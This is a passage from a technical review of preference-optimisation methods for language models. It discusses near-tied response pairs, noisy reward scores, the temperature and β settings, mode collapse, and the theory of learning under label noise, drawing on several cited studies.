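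Huang and colleagues trained two models with SimPO on the 40 per cent of pairs with the highest scores. Length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 2.5 and 6.2 points higher than with a random 40 per cent. In a second experiment, which added 10,000 newly generated pairs to the training data, selecting pairs by score beat selecting them by explicit gap alone by 2.6 to 2.9 points for Llama but by less than 1 point for Gemma. The ranking also depends on β, since a very low β ranks pairs by explicit gap alone and a very high β ranks them by smallest implicit gap alone.

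### Equality, disagreement and error

A gap of 0.2 between two average scores can have at least three causes, and each calls for a different response. The two answers may be equally good, in which case the model has nothing to learn from their order. Raters may also disagree. If half of them give the first answer 10 and the second 7.6, while the other half give them 8 and 10, the averages are 9.0 and 8.8 even though no rater saw a near tie. A soft label near 0.5 would record the split, but a developer might prefer to train for each group separately. Finally, the reward model may have missed a clear difference, in which case the pair needs a new label.

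Random scoring errors mostly affect pairs whose true scores are close. If each score has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5, a true gap of 0.2 appears reversed 39 per cent of the time, while a true gap of 2 shrinks to 0.2 or less only about once in 200 pairs. A clear win usually looks like a tie only when the reward model has a systematic error, as in the example where it scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above a right one.

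A second judge can reveal such errors. Deng and colleagues found that pairs with a wide gap under one strong reward model could be ambiguous under another of similar accuracy. The disagreement alone does not show which judge is wrong. If the labels and the reward model conflict on 25 per cent of pairs, the labels could all be correct and the reward model wrong on that 25 per cent, or each could be independently wrong on about 15 per cent of pairs.

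Training on pairs where the label and the reward model disagree helps to show which is right. On UltraFeedback, following the labels on these pairs gave very poor results, which suggests that the labels were usually wrong, at least by GPT-4's standards. On the dialogue data, pairs with the widest reward-model gaps did no better than random pairs. Pairs with the widest implicit reward gaps, computed from a small model trained on that dataset, gave a win rate of 92.3 per cent, against 82.3. The reward model was probably less reliable on this data, which Deng and colleagues attribute to preferences that were missing from its training.

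Reading the pairs can show that two responses are equally good. In the programming dataset, *When Data is the Algorithm* found small gaps between programs that did the same thing, with extra comments in the preferred version. Another test is to swap the labels. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that this had a small effect on tied summaries, but an even split among raters would explain that result as well as equal quality would.

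Only repeated human ratings can show whether two answers are equally good or people disagree about which is better. Each rater should call a tie or choose inconsistently when asked again if the answers are equally good, but should stick to their own earlier choice if people disagree. None of these selection experiments collected repeated human ratings, and UltraFeedback doesn't contain any because GPT-4 is its only rater.

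## Temperature: sharper preferences against stable training

Scoring errors limit how sharply a loss can usefully separate two close responses. Suppose two responses have true rewards of 9.0 and 8.8, and each measured score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3. The measured gap then has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2 = 0.42 around its true value of 0.2. The order comes out reversed with probability

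Φ(−0.2/0.42) = 0.32

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a measured gap d, a softmax at temperature τ gives the 9.0 response a target share of σ(d/τ). The table shows how far errors of one standard deviation in the gap move that share.

| Temperature | No error | Gap too small | Gap too large | Average share | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
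| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.998 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.47 |

At temperature 1, an ordinary error moves the target by about 0.1, but at temperature 0.1 the same error can move it from 0.88 to 0.10.

Lowering the temperature also strengthens the real signal, but by less than it increases the noise. InfoNCA's average first push on the pair is the average share's distance from one half. This distance grows 3.8 times between temperature 1 and the limit of zero, where labels become hard, while the share's standard deviation grows 4.6 times. If many near-tied pairs share a trait, the average push towards it reaches two standard errors above zero after about 18 pairs at temperature 1 and about 26 with hard labels.

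The larger drawback of harder labels is that noise from near ties grows relative to the push from other pairs. For 9.0 against 3.0, the first push is about 0.50 at all three temperatures, and errors of this size hardly change it. Noise in the near tie's push is a fifth of that 0.50 at temperature 1, but almost as large as the full 0.50 with hard labels.

### Lower α and lower β in practice

Although only the product of α and β matters at InfoNCA's optimum, β had more effect than α in practice. Chen and colleagues varied α from 0.01 to 3.33 and β from 0.0003 to 1 in their one-epoch runs on UltraFeedback.

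Part of the reason may be that the low values of α all produce nearly the same labels. With a score gap of half a point, the better response's target share is 0.99 or more at α = 0.01 and 0.1, 0.82 at 0.33, 0.62 at 1 and 0.54 at 3.33. The values of β differ much more in their effect. A margin of 2 requires the log-ratio of the two responses to shift by 2 at β = 1 but by almost 6,700 at β = 0.0003. One epoch may be enough for a shift of 2 but not for one of 6,700.

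In the same search, DPO, unlike NCA, sometimes failed to improve the model when training moved it too far from its starting point. The best β also varied with the loss, from 0.01 for KTO to 0.5 for IPO, so a value that gives sharp preferences with one loss may not do so with another.

Deng and colleagues describe a breakdown at low β in more detail. They used DPO with β = 0.01 to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct for two epochs on 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs with wide reward gaps. The models answered most questions normally but sometimes produced repeated or chaotic tokens. In one answer about how to chop vegetables safely, words ran together and the text broke into strings of symbols. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell by more than 10 points.

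For Mistral, the log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −400 to −1,400, and that of the rejected responses fell from −600 to −4,600. The log-ratio between them therefore rose by 3,000, which is a margin of 30 at β = 0.01. DPO gives almost no weight to a pair with so large a margin, so most of these pairs can't have been causing the change by the end. Updates from pairs the model had not yet learned probably also changed the log-probabilities of the others, since they all depend on the same model parameters.

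Noisy near ties are unlikely to have caused the breakdown, because these pairs had wide gaps. Low β can evidently do damage even when the labels are clear, by letting the model move too far. Lowering the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁷, or stopping after the first epoch, prevented the breakdown.

Elsewhere in the paper, the same low β of 0.01 was useful for training on less data. With responses generated by Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself, training on 3,000 selected pairs did about as well as training on the full dataset of nearly 60,000. Deng and colleagues argue that this works because a small β keeps more pairs contributing to the gradient after the model has begun to separate them.

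### Adjusting β as margins grow

Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, turn this explanation into a training method. They call DPO's weight on each pair, σ(−m), the learning signal. Their method holds it near 0.40 by changing β after each batch:

β_new = β exp(−η(m − m*))

Here m is the margin computed from the batch's average log-ratio, m* = 0.4 is the target margin, and η = 0.1 sets the speed of adjustment. If the margin exceeds 0.4, β falls, which brings the margin back down. When the log-ratios double, β eventually halves. The adjustment starts only after the signal has dropped to a chosen threshold.

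The rule for stable adjustment is easy to derive. Let x = log β and let Δ be the average log-ratio, so that the margin is m = exp(x)Δ. Each update changes x to x − η(exp(x)Δ − m*). Near the value of x that gives m = m*, the update multiplies any small error in x by 1 − ηm*. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so

0 < ηm* < 2

With m* = 0.4, η must be below 5. In tests, the signal fluctuated widely at η = 5 and failed to follow its target at η = 8. This condition applies only to the adjustment of β and does not guarantee that the language model itself trains stably.

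Qu and colleagues trained Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B on UltraFeedback for one epoch. With a starting β of 0.01, Llama's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 19.2 per cent with DPO and 22.7 with the new method, and Qwen's was 17.2 and 22.1. Llama scored 6.8 before preference training. The next table gives its win rates at other starting values of β.

| Starting β | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
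|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β fixed (%) | 19.2 | 10.4 | 8.7 | 8.3 | 6.6 |
| LSC-DPO (%) | 22.7 | 19.6 | 19.1 | 15.3 | 15.2 |

Using the same learning rate as Deng and colleagues, Qu and colleagues found that DPO did best at the β that caused the breakdown in Deng and colleagues' experiment. The runs differed in their data and starting models, and Qu and colleagues stopped after one epoch. A low β therefore does not necessarily make training unstable, but it leaves less protection if training continues too long.

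The best fixed β was the lowest in the table, so an even lower value might have closed some of the gap with LSC-DPO. Schedules that lowered β between the same two endpoints without feedback scored 19.1 to 20.3 per cent, which suggests that the feedback helps. But much of the evidence comes from AlpacaEval 2. When Qu and colleagues re-tested older public models on Arena-Hard with GPT-4.1 as the judge, every preference-trained model scored below its supervised starting point. DPO, for example, scored 16.3, against 26.4 for the supervised model.

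LSC-DPO uses one β for the whole batch and hard labels for every pair, so it treats a pair with rewards of 9.0 and 8.8 the same as a pair with rewards of 9.0 and 3.0. It keeps training the model to fit both, even when the label on a near tie favours the worse response. None of the experiments varied the amount of label noise.

### The case for picking the top response

Always choosing the response with the higher measured score can still be better than hedging when the scores are noisy. Suppose a model must give one of the two responses in the example and has only the noisy scores to go by. If it always gives the higher-scoring response, its true reward falls short of 9.0 by 0.064 on average, even though the measured order is wrong 32 per cent of the time. If it chooses according to the softmax at temperature 1, the average shortfall is 0.090.

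Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, judges reward learning by this kind of choice. "Greedy" methods fit a reward model to the comparisons so far and then train a policy on it with a KL penalty, without deliberately exploring uncertain responses. Kang measures the temperature-zero regret, which is the true reward of the best response minus that of the response the fitted model ranks first, averaged over prompts. The probabilities of the other responses don't affect this regret.

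Kang proves that this regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons when the data come from the reference policy. If the method instead collects new comparisons with its current policy, the total regret stays below a fixed limit however many rounds it runs. Earlier guarantees for learning the whole KL-regularised policy are weaker, because the error falls only as 1/n after n comparisons, or the total regret grows logarithmically with the number of rounds.

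The proof assumes that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model or its extension to larger sets, that the learner can represent the true reward function, and that it finds the exact best fit. It also assumes that the set of possible reward functions is compact, which rules out unbounded rewards. Most important here, it assumes that the best response to every prompt has a higher reward than every other response by at least some fixed amount, under every reward function the learner considers.

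That last assumption excludes arbitrarily close ties at the top. Kang defends it by arguing that users may not reliably notice very small differences. A lead of 0.2 is allowed, but it makes the guarantee much weaker. Suppose a prompt has two responses whose rewards differ by a known gap, and the learner only has to decide which is higher. Choosing the wrong order raises the average loss on a comparison by 1.52 if the gap is 2, but by only 0.020 if it is 0.2. The exponent in Kang's bound contains the square of this increase, so with the same limit on reward size, the guaranteed rate of learning is about 5,800 times lower for the smaller gap.

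Without a minimum lead, the exponential guarantee disappears. Suppose a learner receives n labels for a single pair and picks the response most of them favour. Its expected loss is about dΦ(−d√n/2) for a small gap d. The gap with the largest expected loss shrinks as n grows, and the loss at that gap is about 0.34/√n. With 100 labels, that gap is about 0.15 and the expected loss is 0.034 points. Near ties are therefore the slowest pairs to learn, but mistakes on them cause the smallest losses.

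Kang's simulation had six possible responses and 20,000 contexts. Regret approached zero well before the 100th comparison, while the policy that collected the data kept choosing responses at random. To meet the assumption, Kang searched for a problem where the best response led by at least 0.2 in every context. The first 46 candidates failed, and the chosen one had a minimum lead of 0.27. Minimum leads this large may therefore be uncommon even in simple problems.

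The theorem supports using a reward model to select the best of several responses. It gives less support for training the policy at a very low temperature, because Kang's online method keeps a fixed KL penalty.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) offer a more direct argument for sharp policies in *Preference learning made easy*. They show that methods which optimise win rate against an opponent can reach the highest possible win rate as the penalty for leaving the reference policy approaches zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the policy with that win rate always gives a response with the highest reward. The gain is small for a near tie. Against an opponent that always gives the 8.8 response, always giving the 9.0 response wins 55 per cent of the time, while splitting evenly between the two wins 52.5 per cent. In their experiments, successful optimisation predicted performance better than did choices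 that change the objective's ideal solution, so a sharper optimum is of little use if it is harder to reach.

### Several good outcomes

Maximising average reward can remove good responses even when their rewards are equal. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* derives this from the gradient of a softmax policy. Let p_i be the probability of outcome i and a_i its advantage, the reward minus the policy's average reward. With very small gradient steps,

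d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one grows faster, and its growth increases its lead.

Suppose two equally good responses start at 40 and 20 per cent, and a bad response starts at 40 per cent. By the time the bad response has fallen to 1 per cent, the formula gives the two good ones 88 and 11 per cent. Their ratio has risen from 2 to 8 even though their rewards are equal. When rewards are nearly tied, the more common response can increase its lead at first even if it is slightly worse.

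The paper's claim that collapse is inevitable is too strong. If every outcome has the same reward, all advantages are zero and the probabilities do not change. With a KL penalty, responses with equal rewards keep, at the optimum, the probability ratio they had under the reference model, so the two good responses would end at 2 to 1.

This protection depends on equally good responses receiving equal scores. With errors of 0.3 points per score, the scores of two equally good responses differ by 0.34 points on average. That gap multiplies the reference ratio by 1.4 at β = 1, by 30 at β = 0.1 and by about 5 × 10¹⁴ at β = 0.01. If the reward model makes the same error consistently, a small β turns that error into a near-certain preference for one of two equally good responses.

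The paper's remedy is to divide each reward by the outcome's current probability. This cancels the advantage that common outcomes have, so the probabilities settle in proportion to the rewards. In a grid world with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled on one, while the scaled version, IPS-GRPO, found all four. The distance from the ideal distribution was 0.028 with GRPO and 0.003 with IPS-GRPO. In a four-dimensional grid the improvement was smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

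Probabilities proportional to reward are plain shares, so they leave a lot of weight on poor responses. Applying the method to exponentiated rewards would instead give a softmax, whose temperature developers could choose.

IPS-GRPO is also harder to apply to long text, because it estimates an outcome's probability from how often that outcome appears in the group. If all eight responses in a group are different texts, each has an estimated probability of 1/8. The scaling then multiplies every reward by eight, and GRPO's division cancels it. To avoid this, the method must count different texts as the same outcome when they share something such as a final answer.

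### Noisy labels near the decision boundary

Theory on noisy labels explains why some preferences can still be learned when many labels are wrong, while others cannot. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) studies two kinds of noise. In the first, each label flips with the same probability ε. In the second, people choose the better response with probability σ(gap/ω), where gap is the difference in reward and ω acts as a temperature, with larger values making the choice more random. Flips of the second kind are most common when the rewards are close.

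Their model has two groups of prompts with opposite preferred answers, and training must find the boundary between the groups. The analysis covers DPO, IPO and SLiC during the early part of training, before the loss has changed much. If the model represents each group as a tight cluster and the clusters are far apart, errors on new prompts stay close to zero until ε comes near one half. The number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to

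1 / (γ²(1 − 2ε)²)

up to logarithmic factors, where γ measures how tightly each group clusters.

If 32 per cent of labels are wrong, as in the scoring example, the second factor raises the requirement to 7.6 times that for clean labels. If 45 per cent are wrong, as when people compare responses with rewards of 9.0 and 8.8 at temperature 1, the requirement is 100 times the clean-label figure. Halving γ also quadruples the requirement.

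In the model with random choices, the reward gap is proportional to a prompt's distance from the boundary, so near ties lie close to the boundary and have flip rates close to one half. The theorem replaces these varying rates with one typical rate, which works because in a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all points in the model lie at about the same distance from the boundary. This may not hold for a real dataset that mixes clear wins with many near ties.

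Im and Li tested the prediction by flipping labels in datasets about a model's stated attitudes. In Llama-3.1-8B, prompts about willingness to make acausal trades formed two groups 18.3 apart, while those about a desire to remove safety precautions formed groups only 5.1 apart. With all three losses, accuracy held up at higher noise rates on the acausal-trade dataset. The instruction-tuned Llama separated the groups in both datasets better and tolerated more noise. A preference that is obvious to people can therefore still be fragile in training if the model represents the two sides similarly.

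### When to train more sharply

The noise in the scores suggests a starting point for the temperature. In the noisy-judge model behind Luce's rule, an error of 1.28 points per score corresponds to temperature 1, so an error of 0.3 corresponds to about 0.23. At that temperature, a measured gap of 0.2 gives the higher-scored response a target share of 0.70. If true gaps vary much more widely than the errors, the measured order has a 68 per cent chance of being right, which is close to that share. The target share would be too high at a temperature of 0.1 and too low at 1.

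More accurate reward scores justify a lower temperature. Averaging four independent scores for each response halves the error and cuts the chance of ranking two responses in the wrong order from 32 to 17 per cent. Running the same deterministic reward model four times doesn't help, because it makes the same error each time. An exact checker, such as a program that tests code, allows very sharp targets if small differences in its scores matter. Flatter targets are safer when reward noise is large compared with the gaps between rewards, because sharp targets can amplify the noise, as can dividing by a group's standard deviation.

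Off-policy training on a fixed dataset repeats each wrong label in every epoch, so sharp targets need reliable labels and early stopping. On-policy training samples new responses, so independent errors can average out. A reward model's consistent errors remain, however, and a sharper policy produces a narrower range of responses to learn from. There is little direct evidence on which setting tolerates more sharpness. Gupta and colleagues, for instance, did not test the weighted version of REFA on-policy.

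For a problem with one correct answer, concentrating probability on that answer does little harm if the checker is sound. For essays, recommendations or molecular designs, a moderate β keeps several good responses available without necessarily keeping bad ones. In the running example, β = 1 barely changes the ratio between the near-tied responses but makes the response scored 3.0 about 400 times less likely relative to the best one.
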